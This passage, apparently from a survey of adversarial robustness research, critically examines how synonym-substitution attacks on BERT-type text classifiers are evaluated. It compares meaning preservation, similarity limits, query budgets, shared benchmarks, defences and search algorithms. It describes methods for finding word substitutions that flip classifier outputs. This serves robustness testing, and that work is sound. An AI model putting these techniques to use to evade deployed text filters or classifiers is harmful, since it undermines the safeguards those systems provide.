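Ratings like these depend on the instructions. In a trial run with word pairs alone, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining the difference.

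From the ratings they estimated how many successful attacks are valid, where a valid attack is one in which every substitution is acceptable:

P(valid attack) = Σ P(*i* words changed) × *v*ⁱ

Here *v* is the share of acceptable substitutions, which is 24% for TextFooler. A TextFooler text with one changed word therefore has a 24% chance of being valid, and one with three changed words has a 1.4% chance. Over all successful attacks, about 4% of TextFooler's and about 1% of BAE's come out as valid. This is the basis for the paper's headline claim that between 96% and 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

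Nobody rated whole texts for this estimate. The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues accept that this is untrue, but argue that it makes the estimate too generous to the attacks. The larger problem is that one clumsy word makes the whole text invalid, even if its class remains obvious. "A riveting and surprisingly romantic motorbike" fails the standard, but it is still praise. So about 4% of TextFooler's texts can be valid by this estimate even though people in the 2023 survey gave the correct class for 72% of altered texts. Accuracy under attack counts correct classes, so the survey is a better guide than the estimate to how misleading that accuracy is.

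### Raising the similarity limits

Morris and colleagues then adjusted TextFooler. They kept its greedy search but used human judgements to set new minimum cosine similarities of 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences. They also added LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, and rejected any substitution that it flagged as introducing an error. The table compares the original and adjusted attacks on BERT.

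| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Success rate, before | Success rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

They concluded that BERT is fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. The greedy search could have missed many successful alterations, but a genetic search that used over a hundred times as many queries only raised the success rate on one-sentence reviews from 10.6% to 12.0%.

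Most of the fall comes from the word limit. On IMDB, the success rate was 15.0% without the grammar check, 45.0% without the sentence limit and 87.1% without the word limit. The last figure is slightly above the original attack's 85.0%, so even a sentence limit of 0.98 did little by itself. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found a likely reason. When they replaced up to ten words of an AG News text with random common words, the Universal Sentence Encoder still gave an average similarity of roughly 0.80 or more. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms.

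Hauser and colleagues object that the adjusted limits, set where people agree on average, also exclude substitutions that people accepted at lower similarities. The adjusted attack therefore leaves out some fair tests, and a classifier could fail them without anyone noticing. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) chose a minimum of 0.95 for its own sentence comparison after experiments that included 400 annotated pairs from Morris and colleagues. A threshold such as 0.95 or 0.98 is hard to interpret without knowing which encoder produces the similarities.

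Chiang and Lee also noticed that the adjusted attack often changes only the form of a word. A limit on word similarity rarely blocks such changes, because words like "compare" and "compares" have very similar embeddings. The grammar check should catch the resulting errors but often misses them. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form in 1,039 correct AG News texts, LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per text. A text with bad grammar can still be a fair test. BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when the adjusted attack changed "film" to "films". The plural wouldn't change a reader's judgement, so the classifier made a real mistake.

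### The drift from the original text

Hauser and colleagues measured how much of TextFooler's success comes from checking each altered text only against the version just before it, which lets the text drift from the original. They ran TextFooler with no sentence-similarity limit, with the usual limit, and with the same limit but comparing each altered text with the original. They also tried stricter limits, again comparing with the original.

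They attacked an ordinary fine-tuned BERT and one trained with data augmentation. The augmentation takes the words that matter most to the classifier, up to 40% of each training text, and replaces them with randomly chosen neighbours above the attack's own word limit. The model then trains on both versions. A further defence, which they call post-processing, makes eight copies of each text to be classified, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each copy (leaving stop words alone), and adds up the logits. The table gives attack success rates on AG News.

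| TextFooler's limits | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Augmentation and post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words 0.5, no sentence limit | 88.79% | 55.58% | 4.49% |
| Words 0.5, sentences 0.88 against the previous version | 84.99% | 52.37% | 3.93% |
| Words 0.5, sentences 0.88 against the original | 24.95% | 16.11% | 3.31% |
| Words 0.8, sentences 0.90 against the original | 7.51% | 4.50% | 0.99% |

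The second row is TextFooler as testers usually run it. Its sentence limit lowers the success rate against ordinary BERT by less than four points, but the same limit lowers it by 64 points when the altered text is compared with the original. On Yelp, switching to the comparison with the original lowers the success rate from 90.47% to 49.22%. The classifier, K and the greedy search stay the same, so much of TextFooler's reported success came from texts that the rule in its own paper would have excluded. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for its title, because it comes from direct attacks on an undefended model and does not depend on an estimate of validity.

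The figures in the last column are much weaker evidence because Hauser and colleagues ran the attack against the augmented classifier alone, then applied post-processing to the altered texts that had fooled it. On AG News, this restored the correct answer for 92.49% of TextFooler's successes, which gives the 3.93% in the second row (52.37 × (1 − 0.9249)). Hauser and colleagues acknowledged that a real attacker would query the whole system. They expected such an attack to remain difficult but left the test to future work.

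The 4.49% therefore shows that altered texts are fragile, since random changes to their words usually undo the attack. It doesn't show how well the full defence would work against an attacker who could see its output. Moraffah and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 also didn't include such an attacker, whereas the purification defence faced direct attacks and did far worse.

### Whether a shorter candidate list preserves meaning

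Many altered texts are poor, but this doesn't mean testers should use K = 12, because K limits candidates by rank rather than by closeness in meaning. One word may have twenty good substitutes while another has none. Similarity limits restrict closeness directly. Where they already leave fewer than twelve candidates, cutting K from 50 to 12 changes nothing. This is probably common under the adjusted limits, because the attack needed only 27 queries per one-sentence review and must have used most of them to rank the words.

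Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had changed in AG News and examined the candidate substitutes for each, which were its 30 nearest neighbours. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms in the sense used in the sentence. Another 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense, as "urge" is for "recommend", and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. The remaining 27.22 were none of these.

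This limits how much a shorter list can help. Even if every synonym and word form ranked among the nearest twelve, they would make up fewer than three of the twelve on average. By the WordNet standard, then, most of the list of 12 would be unsuitable, as most of the list of 50 is. That standard is strict, since a word can suit a sentence without being listed as a synonym, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge the remaining words. They say only that a smaller K might reduce the number of invalid words, and they did not test this.

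Similarity limits can't remove every bad substitute from the list either. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity separates true synonyms well from antonyms and random words, but poorly from synonyms in the wrong sense. Hauser and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between similarity and human approval. The two results are compatible, because the substitutions that Hauser and colleagues tested included many from BAE and BERT-ATTACK that were far from the original word in meaning, and similarity easily separates these from close neighbours. In the ratings for the four attacks, K was also a poor guide to how many substitutions people accepted. TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and BAE all used about 50 candidates, but people accepted 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's.

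Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack*, varied only K. When they raised it from 10 to 50 in attacks on BERT with AG News, the success rate rose by 19% and the number of queries by 121%. The automatic measures of text quality improved slightly. The attack changed 15% fewer words, added 5.3% fewer grammatical errors and produced texts 0.94% more similar to the originals. A plausible explanation is that, although a longer list of candidates contains worse words, the attack finds a damaging word sooner and can leave the rest of the text alone.

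These measures are automatic, and two of them rely on a sentence encoder and a grammar checker with the weaknesses that Chiang and Lee found. No published study seems to have had people compare texts from the same attack at a small and a large K. So the claim that K = 12 gives a fairer test than K = 50 has no direct support, and the indirect evidence slightly favours the opposite view.

Zhan and colleagues also built two standard allowed sets, both with K = 20. The first, meant to produce inconspicuous texts, takes candidates from HowNet, a hand-built dictionary of word meanings, and requires a sentence similarity of 0.95, measured by BERTScore. The second, meant to fool the classifier as often as possible, uses words predicted by RoBERTa and has no similarity limits. With TextFooler's search, the success rate on AG News was 8.33% for the first set and 85.15% for the second, although a report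 that gave only the candidate count would describe both tests identically.

They recommend the unrestricted set for testing robustness because it yields many adversarial examples. That advice is hard to accept as it stands, because Hauser and colleagues' raters rejected nearly all the substitutions from BERT's predictions, and RoBERTa's are unlikely to be much better. Many of the apparent failures in such a test could be correct answers to texts whose meaning has changed.

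### What a defence has to answer for

Altered texts that no longer mean the same may lower the scores of good defences more than those of undefended classifiers. A robust classifier forces the attack to change more words, and each change could alter the meaning. Some of the accuracy that purification loses at K = 50 could therefore come from answers that readers would call correct. Testers could check this by showing people the texts that fooled the defended and undefended classifiers, and counting only those that readers still assign to the original class.

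Without that check, a claim of robustness has to hold for every substitution in the allowed set. If a defence's developers say that it resists any substitution from a word's 50 nearest neighbours, one such substitution that changes the answer refutes the claim, however odd the word. They can instead claim robustness to a smaller set with stricter similarity limits, but they should choose that set before the test and apply it to every defence in the comparison. A result at K = 12 is valid for 12 candidates and misleads only when readers take it to cover near-synonyms in general.

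The right limits also depend on the attacker. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal copies of documents. The readers of these copies know that someone has altered the text and don't mind, as long as they can follow it. A filter for these copies must handle clumsy substitutions that would look suspicious in a product review, so testing it under a strict similarity limit would hide its weaknesses.

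Recent evaluations mostly take their limits from earlier work. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for example, uses the TextAttack defaults, which include the 0.5 word limit and the drifting sentence comparison. In *RTD-Guard* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues reused a 2022 collection of altered texts to test a detector, which flags suspicious texts before anyone relies on the classifier's answer. The collection includes texts altered by both TextFooler and the adjusted version, so results on it show which detectors depend on clumsy substitutions.

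One older detector flags texts to which a language model assigns low probability. Its score on AG News falls from 88.6 against TextFooler to 65.9 against the adjusted attack, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation 100. RTD-Guard, which looks for words that seem out of place in their context, falls only from 98.4 to 97.5. But the altered texts in the collection were made to fool BERT alone, so these scores, like Hauser and colleagues' 4.49%, come from an attack that never queried the defence.

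## A shared benchmark that fixed the attack's limits

Li and colleagues designed their 2021 benchmark to test every defence against the same attacks under the same limits. Earlier papers used different synonym sources, query limits and limits on the share of words that could change, and most tested very few attacks. A defence could therefore score higher than others simply because its test was easier. The benchmark tests eleven defences, all built on BERT, against TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-ATTACK. No defence may have access to the attackers' synonym list.

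### The four limits

| Limit | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate count, K | 50 | 50 |
| Modification cap | 30% | 10% |
| Minimum sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Query budget for a text of L words | 50 × L | 50 × L |

To choose K, Li and colleagues ran five greedy attacks on undefended BERT, raising K while holding the other limits fixed. Each increase lowered accuracy under attack by less, and above K = 50 accuracy hardly changed, so they set K to 50 to limit the number of poor synonyms. They chose the modification caps in the same way. The cap is lower on IMDB, at 10%, because its reviews are nearly five times as long as AG News texts. That still allows about 20 changes in an average review, compared with 13 in an average AG News text.

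However, the curve that levels off at K = 50 is for undefended BERT, which has little accuracy left to lose by then. A defended classifier has more, so its accuracy might keep falling at higher values of K, but Li and colleagues show no such curve for a defence. It is also unclear which candidates they used to choose K. They say the attacks in that experiment took candidates from GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, but for the main tests they name the embeddings adjusted for synonyms. This may only be loose wording, but a word's fiftieth neighbour is not the same in the two sets.

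The limits change TextFooler less than one might expect from the table. The TextAttack library already gives it 50 candidates and a minimum similarity of 0.84, so only the modification cap and the query budget are new. TextBugger changes more because its original version uses only five neighbours of each word.

### The query budget and the attacks it kept out

The budget of K × L is the maximum number of queries a greedy attack can use to test substitutions. Li and colleagues call heavier querying "especially unfair to defenders", because almost no model can stay accurate against it. They also had to limit the computation needed for testing. RanMASK classifies 100 masked copies of an AG News text for every query, so testing it against TextFooler alone took more than 50 million classifications.

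Whether heavy querying is unfair depends on what the score is for. If a website blocks users who submit thousands of variants of the same text, a query budget reflects the attackers it faces. But harmful alterations still exist under a budget and are only harder to find. If almost every model would fail under heavy querying, the benchmark's accuracies, even for the best defences, must be well above worst-case accuracy.

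The average budgets follow from the average text lengths of 44 and 208 words:

| | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Average query budget | 2,200 | 10,400 |
| TextFooler's queries, undefended BERT | 317 | 488 |
| TextFooler's queries, FreeLB++ | 419 | 1,026 |
| Highest average for any defence and attack | 662 | 2,372 |

Even the highest average query counts are less than a third of the budget on AG News and less than a quarter on IMDB. Jin and colleagues had already found that TextFooler needs two to eight queries per word, and fewer per word in longer texts, whereas the budget allows fifty per word.

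The query budget could hardly ever stop a greedy attack, because trying all 50 candidates for every word would exceed it only by the L queries spent on ranking the words. The modification cap can end the search much earlier. In a 44-word text, if each of the first 13 words the attack tries yields a useful replacement, it reaches the cap after at most 44 + 13 × 50 = 694 queries. RanMASK's averages on AG News, between 583 and 662 queries, are not far below this.

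Li and colleagues tried two attacks that aren't greedy, the genetic attack and a particle swarm attack, which moves a population of altered texts towards the best ones found so far. They report in a footnote that both took a long time and performed poorly within the budget, so they left them out of the benchmark.

This result was predictable because the budget is based on what a greedy search needs. When Zhan and colleagues gave both searches their less restrictive allowed set on AG News, the swarm search changed BERT's answer on 94% of texts and TextFooler's search on 85%. But the swarm search needed about 14,800 queries per success, nearly seven times the benchmark's average budget. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to greedy attacks, and a defence that merely confuses a greedy search gets full credit.

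### What FreeLB++ changes in training

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own entry in the benchmark. It modifies FreeLB, which trains a classifier on the shifts in the word embeddings that hurt it most:

minimise over θ the average of max loss(f(X + δ; θ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here X stands for the embeddings of a text, y for its true class and θ for the classifier's parameters. The shift δ may have at most the length ε, usually 0.01. FreeLB looks for the worst shift in several steps. At each step it computes the gradient g, the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and moves δ a fixed distance α that way. If δ has become longer than ε, FreeLB then shortens it to fit:

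δ ← Π(δ + α g/‖g‖)

The symbol Π stands for the shortening. FreeLB++ leaves it out and takes more steps. After *t* steps, δ can be at most *t* × α from its starting point, so the number of steps now limits how far the search can go. Li and colleagues suggest that small shifts prepare a classifier only for weak attacks. Clean accuracy was highest with five steps, and accuracy under attack was highest with thirty. Both fell with more than thirty steps, perhaps because the shifted embeddings no longer resembled the original text.

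They also relaxed the limit gradually for both FreeLB and PGD-K, an older method that searches in the same way. The experiment appears to have used AG News, judging by the clean accuracies. The figures are accuracies under attack.

| Limit ε | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-ATTACK | PGD-K, TextFooler | PGD-K, BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.5% | 43.6% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| 0.1 | 36.1% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
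| none | 45.8% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 45.3% |

Removing the limit improved FreeLB by 15.3 points under TextFooler but not at all under BERT-ATTACK. The same change improved PGD-K by 13.8 points under BERT-ATTACK. FreeLB's results therefore can't be due only to larger shifts preparing a classifier for a word's neighbours in the embeddings, which TextFooler uses, and not for words that BERT predicts from the context. Li and colleagues don't offer another explanation.

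### The best defence depends on the attack

The main results include SAFER, which combines a classifier's outputs on copies of the text in which random words are replaced with synonyms. These tests required both SAFER and RanMASK to return averaged logits, although both are more accurate when they return votes. The table gives accuracy under attack.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-ATTACK | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-ATTACK |
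|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| FreeLB | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| SAFER | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

On AG News, FreeLB++ scores 13.6 points higher than RanMASK under TextFooler but 7.7 points lower under BERT-ATTACK. Both gaps exceed the margin of error, which is a little over 4 points. Six of the other ten defences, including the original FreeLB, score higher than FreeLB++ under BERT-ATTACK, but only RanMASK's lead exceeds that margin. FreeLB++ has higher clean accuracy than RanMASK, at 95.1% versus 91.7%.

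A later table in the same paper lists RanMASK's 49.5% under TextBugger instead of BERT-ATTACK. That is probably a copying error, since the main table gives matching success rates and query counts. If the main table is wrong instead, RanMASK's score under BERT-ATTACK is 45.0%, which is still ahead of FreeLB++ but within the margin of error.

On IMDB, FreeLB++ comes first under all three attacks, leading SAFER by 5.8, 2.9 and 1.4 points. The last two leads could be due to chance, though Li and colleagues describe FreeLB++'s lead on IMDB as large.

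The way settings were chosen also favoured FreeLB++. Li and colleagues took the other defences' settings mostly from the original papers, but they studied how the number of steps in FreeLB++ affected accuracy under these same three attacks. PGD-K scores 24.8% under TextFooler in the main AG News results and 45.2% in the experiment without the limit, which would put it second. Some of the older methods might therefore have ranked much higher with better settings.

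### The same undefended BERT in different papers

If the shared limits make results comparable, undefended BERT should score about the same in every paper that uses them. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested AdvFooler, a defence that adds random noise inside the classifier at every query, and state that they followed the benchmark's guidelines. Their baseline for undefended BERT under TextFooler can be compared with the same baseline from tests that did not use the benchmark's caps.

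| Test | K | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, 2019 | 50 | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| 2021 benchmark | 50 | 19.1% | 10.3% |
| Purification paper | 50 | 19.4% | 2.8% |
| Purification paper | 12 | 32.8% | 20.4% |
| AdvFooler paper | 50 | 36.8% | 11.9% |

The AdvFooler paper's scores nearly match the benchmark's on IMDB but differ by 17.7 points on AG News. BERT was more accurate on AG News under the AdvFooler paper's attack with 50 candidates than under the purification paper's attack with 12. The TextFooler results in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) are closer to the lower scores. Its success rates against BERT were 84.2% on AG News and 98.9% on IMDB, which would leave accuracies of roughly 15% and 1%.

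The choice of test texts can't explain the 17.7-point difference, which has a margin of error of about 4 points. The stated limits don't explain it either. Hoang and colleagues list the modification cap twice and omit the similarity limit, which looks like a slip. TextAttack applies the 0.84 limit to TextFooler by default, and an attack without that limit would have been stronger and left BERT with lower accuracy, not higher.

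A better clue is that TextFooler averaged 317 queries per text in both papers, even though it failed about twice as often in Hoang and colleagues' test. Failed attacks usually take more queries, because they continue until they run out of words or permitted changes. In the 2021 benchmark, the attack averaged 411 queries per text against a defence with 37.5% accuracy, which is close to Hoang and colleagues' baseline. Fewer candidates may have reached the classifier in the AdvFooler tests, for example because a filter in the code was stricter.

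A small difference in code could have such an effect. When Hauser and colleagues stopped TextFooler from drifting away from the original text, its success rate fell by 60 points on AG News and by less on the longer Yelp reviews. A milder change of this kind could explain why the AdvFooler results differ from the benchmark's on short news items but hardly at all on long reviews, though neither paper shows that such a change occurred.

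The classifiers may also have differed. Hoang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for ten passes through the training data and searched a wide range of learning rates. Training affects how confident a classifier is, and extreme confidence can make it harder for the attack to identify which words matter. Raman and colleagues found only a small spread between training runs, which suggests that repeating the same recipe would not produce such a gap, but a different recipe might. Running each group's attack code on the other group's classifier could separate the two causes.

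The purification paper's baseline is similarly hard to explain. For their main results, Linyang Li and colleagues used the same 1,000 test texts as the original TextFooler work, so the choice of texts can't be the reason. At K = 50, undefended BERT scored 6.9 points higher on AG News and 10.8 points lower on IMDB than in Jin and colleagues' test. Because the differences go in opposite directions, an attack that is stronger or weaker overall can't explain them either.

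Comparing each defence with the undefended BERT in the same paper removes some of these differences. The table shows each defence's gain in accuracy under TextFooler, in percentage points.

| Defence and dataset | 2021 benchmark | AdvFooler paper |
|---|---|---|
| FreeLB, AG News | 12.5 | 13.1 |
| RanMASK, AG News | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| FreeLB, IMDB | 19.1 | 17.0 |
| RanMASK, IMDB | 11.7 | 23.9 |

On AG News the gains agree closely, although the baselines are far apart. On IMDB the baselines agree, but RanMASK's gain is twice as large in the AdvFooler paper, which puts RanMASK ahead of FreeLB instead of behind it. Matching baselines therefore don't guarantee that the defences were implemented in the same way.

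Hoang and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, so comparing it with AdvFooler means using figures from two studies. On AG News, FreeLB++ scored 51.5% in the benchmark and AdvFooler scored 50.1%, but FreeLB++ gained 32.4 points over its baseline, while AdvFooler gained 13.3.

Results under BERT-ATTACK vary even more. InfoBERT, a training method based on information theory, keeps 42.4% accuracy on AG News in the benchmark and 56.0% in the AdvFooler paper, but only 15.6% in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024). The 2024 paper's attack averaged 598 queries, compared with 393 in the benchmark, so it probably had looser limits. Under TextBugger, InfoBERT's accuracy is higher in the 2024 paper (50.7%) than in the benchmark (36.3%). The 2024 paper's TextBugger attack used about half as many queries as the benchmark's, as one would expect if it kept the original five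 neighbours.

Other researchers have adopted only some of the limits. Raman and colleagues used the two modification caps and left the query budget and everything else at the default. This should be nearly the same test as using all the limits for TextFooler, because the query budget rarely matters, but it may not be for TextBugger, because the default list of neighbours is much shorter.

### A broader benchmark in 2025

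Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, criticised the 2021 benchmark for covering only text classification, two datasets and defences from before 2021. Their own benchmark has six datasets. Two contain single sentences from film reviews. In the others, the model must decide whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (SciTail), or which of several answers to a common-sense question is right (SIQA and CSQA). Wang and Lin tested BERT, two later models of the same type (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and BGE-M3, a newer embedding model with 567 million parameters.

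Wang and Lin left out generative language models because two small ones, with 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, did worse than BERT-type models on unaltered texts in preliminary tests. They argue that high accuracy under attack means little if clean accuracy is poor. That is a sound reason for excluding those two models, but we can't infer from it how larger ones would do.

They compared seven existing defences and one of their own, all of which work without synonym lists and with any model architecture. Methods that train with a raised temperature, which softens the classifier's probabilities, performed best. The comparison did not include RanMASK, SAFER or FreeLB++, or use the AG News or IMDB datasets, so no score can be checked directly against the 2021 results.

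FreeLB appears in both benchmarks, with very different results. Under TextFooler, it improved BERT by 12.5 points on AG News in 2021, but by only 2.0 on one of the film-review datasets in 2025, from 6.6% to 8.6%. Wang and Lin used the default settings from the 2021 benchmark's code, with five steps of 0.03, a starting shift of 0.05 and a limit of 1. By the 2021 paper's formula, the shift can't exceed 0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20, so the limit never applies. Their FreeLB is therefore effectively FreeLB++ with five steps instead of thirty. The small gain could come from the low number of steps, the short texts or the attack's looser limits.

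Wang and Lin took a step back from the 2021 limits by running TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings, which set no modification cap for TextFooler. They mention three attacks but name only these two, and they used only TextFooler on the common-sense tasks. Their benchmark also omits BERT-ATTACK, the attack that reversed the ranking of FreeLB++ and RanMASK on AG News.

They did use whole test sets instead of samples. For the four datasets with a separate test set, this meant between 1,066 and 1,821 texts each, so the margin of error is only slightly smaller than with a sample of 1,000. The main benefit is that anyone who repeats the test will use the same texts.

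Wang and Lin attribute their choice of attacks to what the common toolkits offer. They note that TextAttack has only attacks developed before 2021 and that OpenAttack has none later than 2020. This is no longer quite true of TextAttack, whose list of 24 attacks in October 2026 includes two from 2021 and LEAP, a swarm attack from 2023. But the age of the toolkits doesn't explain why both attacks in the 2025 benchmark are greedy, because TextAttack's list also includes two older attacks that aren't, a genetic attack from 2018 and a swarm attack from 2020.

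## The same substitutions searched by different algorithms and with larger budgets

TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-ATTACK all search greedily, so a good score against them may only mean that the search missed the texts that fool the classifier. To check this, a tester has to keep the allowed substitutions fixed and change only the search.

For example, "Utterly gripping" is a two-word review whose true class is positive. The attack may replace "utterly" with "totally" or "wholly", and "gripping" with "arresting". This makes six possible texts, including the original, and the table gives an invented probability of "positive" for each.

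| | gripping | arresting |
|---|---|---|
| utterly | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| totally | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| wholly | 0.94 | 0.35 |

TextFooler keeps a replacement only if it lowers the probability of the true class or changes the classifier's answer. That probability is 0.90 for the original text, and each of the three replacements raises it when made alone. The attack therefore rejects all three, whichever word it tries first, and the review counts as correctly classified. "Wholly arresting", which combines two replacements, lowers the probability to 0.35, and the classifier gets it wrong. An exhaustive search would find it by trying all five altered texts.

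Beam search also finds "Wholly arresting". At each step, it tries every permitted one-word substitution in the texts it holds and keeps the best few results, even if they are no better than the original. The number it keeps is the beam width. With a width of 2, it holds "Totally gripping" and "Utterly arresting" after the first step, then replaces "Utterly" with "Wholly" and succeeds. With a width of 1, it would hold only "Totally gripping", move on to "Totally arresting" at 0.88 and fail.

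Real texts have far too many permitted versions to search exhaustively, so any practical algorithm can miss a successful alteration. How often it does must be measured experimentally.

### Search algorithms compared on the same allowed sets

In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared search algorithms using the same candidate substitutions and similarity limits. They had noticed that papers proposing a new algorithm often changed the candidates or limits as well, so nobody could tell which change had raised the success rate. For example, Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack although the two attacks filtered their texts differently. The original genetic and swarm attacks also combined pairs of altered texts without checking that the result still met the limits, so Yoo and colleagues added that check.

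They built three allowed sets, with candidates from synonym-adjusted embeddings, from HowNet and from WordNet. In all three, a substitute needed the same part of speech as the original word, and the attack could change each word at most once. Every similarity limit was a strict 0.9, and there was no modification cap.

The algorithms included TextFooler's importance-ranked greedy search and a plain greedy search without the ranking. At each step, plain greedy search tries every candidate for every unchanged word and keeps the best single change, which makes it a beam search of width 1. The genetic and swarm searches each hold 60 altered texts for up to 20 rounds. In each round, the genetic search picks a random word in each text, makes the best available substitution and combines the more successful texts. The swarm search evaluates substitutions for every word before it picks one, and combines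 each text with the best versions found so far.

The next table gives results for BERT on Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms and no query limit. L is the number of words and K the number of candidates. The query averages cover successful attacks only.

| Search | Queries grow with | Average queries | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | L × K | 238 | 54.3% |
| Plain greedy | L² × K | 1,480 | 63.2% |
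| Beam, width 8 | 8 × L² × K | 9,674 | 67.3% |
| Genetic | 60 × 20 × K | 8,257 | 62.1% |
| Swarm | 60 × 20 × L × K | 28,971 | 74.9% |

The ranked greedy attack failed on 45.7% of the reviews and the swarm search on 25.1%. So at least 45% of the reviews that looked safe under a TextFooler-style search had a permitted alteration that fools BERT. The true share may be higher, because the swarm search isn't exhaustive either.

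The gap varies widely with the texts and the set of allowed substitutions. The film reviews below are single sentences. SNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide how the second sentence relates to the first. All figures are attack success rates against BERT.

| Dataset and candidates | Ranked greedy | Plain greedy | Beam, width 8 | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, embeddings | 33.7% | 39.5% | 42.7% | 47.2% |
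| Yelp, HowNet | 91.9% | 93.2% | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Yelp, WordNet | 54.3% | 63.2% | 67.3% | 74.9% |
| Film reviews, embeddings | 17.0% | 20.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Film reviews, HowNet | 53.6% | 78.6% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Film reviews, WordNet | 54.0% | 59.4% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| SNLI, embeddings | 18.5% | 19.8% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| SNLI, HowNet | 84.8% | 87.3% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
| SNLI, WordNet | 46.7% | 49.6% | 52.6% | 51.9% |

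The best search beats the ranked greedy one by between 1.6 and 28.8 points. On SNLI with embeddings, so few candidates pass the limits that plain greedy search needs only seven queries per success, and a better algorithm can find few additional successes. On Yelp with HowNet, nearly every review has so many successful alterations that even the simplest search finds one. The choice of algorithm matters most between these extremes. A good defence is likely to put a classifier in this middle range, because it makes successful alterations rarer without eliminating them.

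Beam and swarm search ranked highest in nearly every test. Across the two classifiers that Yoo and colleagues attacked, swarm search succeeded only 1.2% more often than beam search on average but used 6.3 times as many queries, leaving out one extreme case. Genetic search needed more queries than the wide beam in 11 of 15 comparisons but had a higher success rate in only one.

Even so, the allowed set had a larger effect than the algorithm. On Yelp, replacing the embedding candidates with HowNet's raised the success rate of the ranked greedy search from 33.7% to 91.9%, whereas replacing the algorithm with swarm search raised it only to 47.2%. Zhan and colleagues separated search from allowed set in the same way on AG News, and their success rates differed far more between the two standard sets than between TextFooler's search and swarm search. When two published tests use different allowed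 sets and different algorithms, the allowed set is therefore the first place to look for an explanation of their results. But while a paper can state its allowed set in full, readers can't tell from a single result how many successful alterations the search missed.

### Why the ranked search misses so much

Pairs such as "Wholly arresting" explain only part of the shortfall. Yoo and colleagues suggest in an appendix that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, meaning that each replacement adds less damage than it would have if made earlier. If attacks were submodular, two replacements that are harmless alone could not do great damage together, and greedy search would work well. They did not test this directly, but plain greedy search came within 6.4 points of the wide beam on every row of the table, which suggests that such pairs are fairly uncommon in undefended BERT.

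Ranked greedy search lost far more on film reviews with HowNet, where it reached 53.6%, compared with 78.6% for plain greedy search. The two differ mainly in the order in which they change words. Ranked search fixes its order before trying any substitutes, so it may change an important word that has no damaging synonym. Each change also makes the sentence less similar to the original, so a strict limit on sentence similarity can then rule out more useful changes later. PWWS, which considers the effect of each word's best synonym when setting the order, reached 73.6% in the same test but needed almost as many queries as plain greedy search.

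With WordNet synonyms on film reviews, attacking words in random order succeeded 53.4% of the time, almost as often as attacking them in order of importance (54.0%). Jin and colleagues had found a very large difference between random choice and the importance ranking on the same kind of text, but they had held the share of changed words constant. Without a cap on changes, the attack can work through the whole text, so a bad order often only means that it changes more words. The ranking still helps when texts are long and there are many candidate substitutes (91.9% success against 72.3% for random order on Yelp with HowNet). A defence that hides which words matter will therefore score better in a test that caps the number of changes, even if an attacker without a cap would eventually reach those words.

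A more thorough search can also alter the text less. Yoo and colleagues compared the algorithms on texts that all of them had attacked successfully. On Yelp with embedding candidates, the wide beam changed 3.2% of the words and the ranked greedy search 6.9%, and the beam's texts were slightly more similar to the originals. Testers therefore have a good reason to strengthen the search before enlarging K, since a larger K may admit words that damage the meaning, whereas a better search finds less conspicuous changes among the substitutes already allowed.

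### When greedy search is good enough

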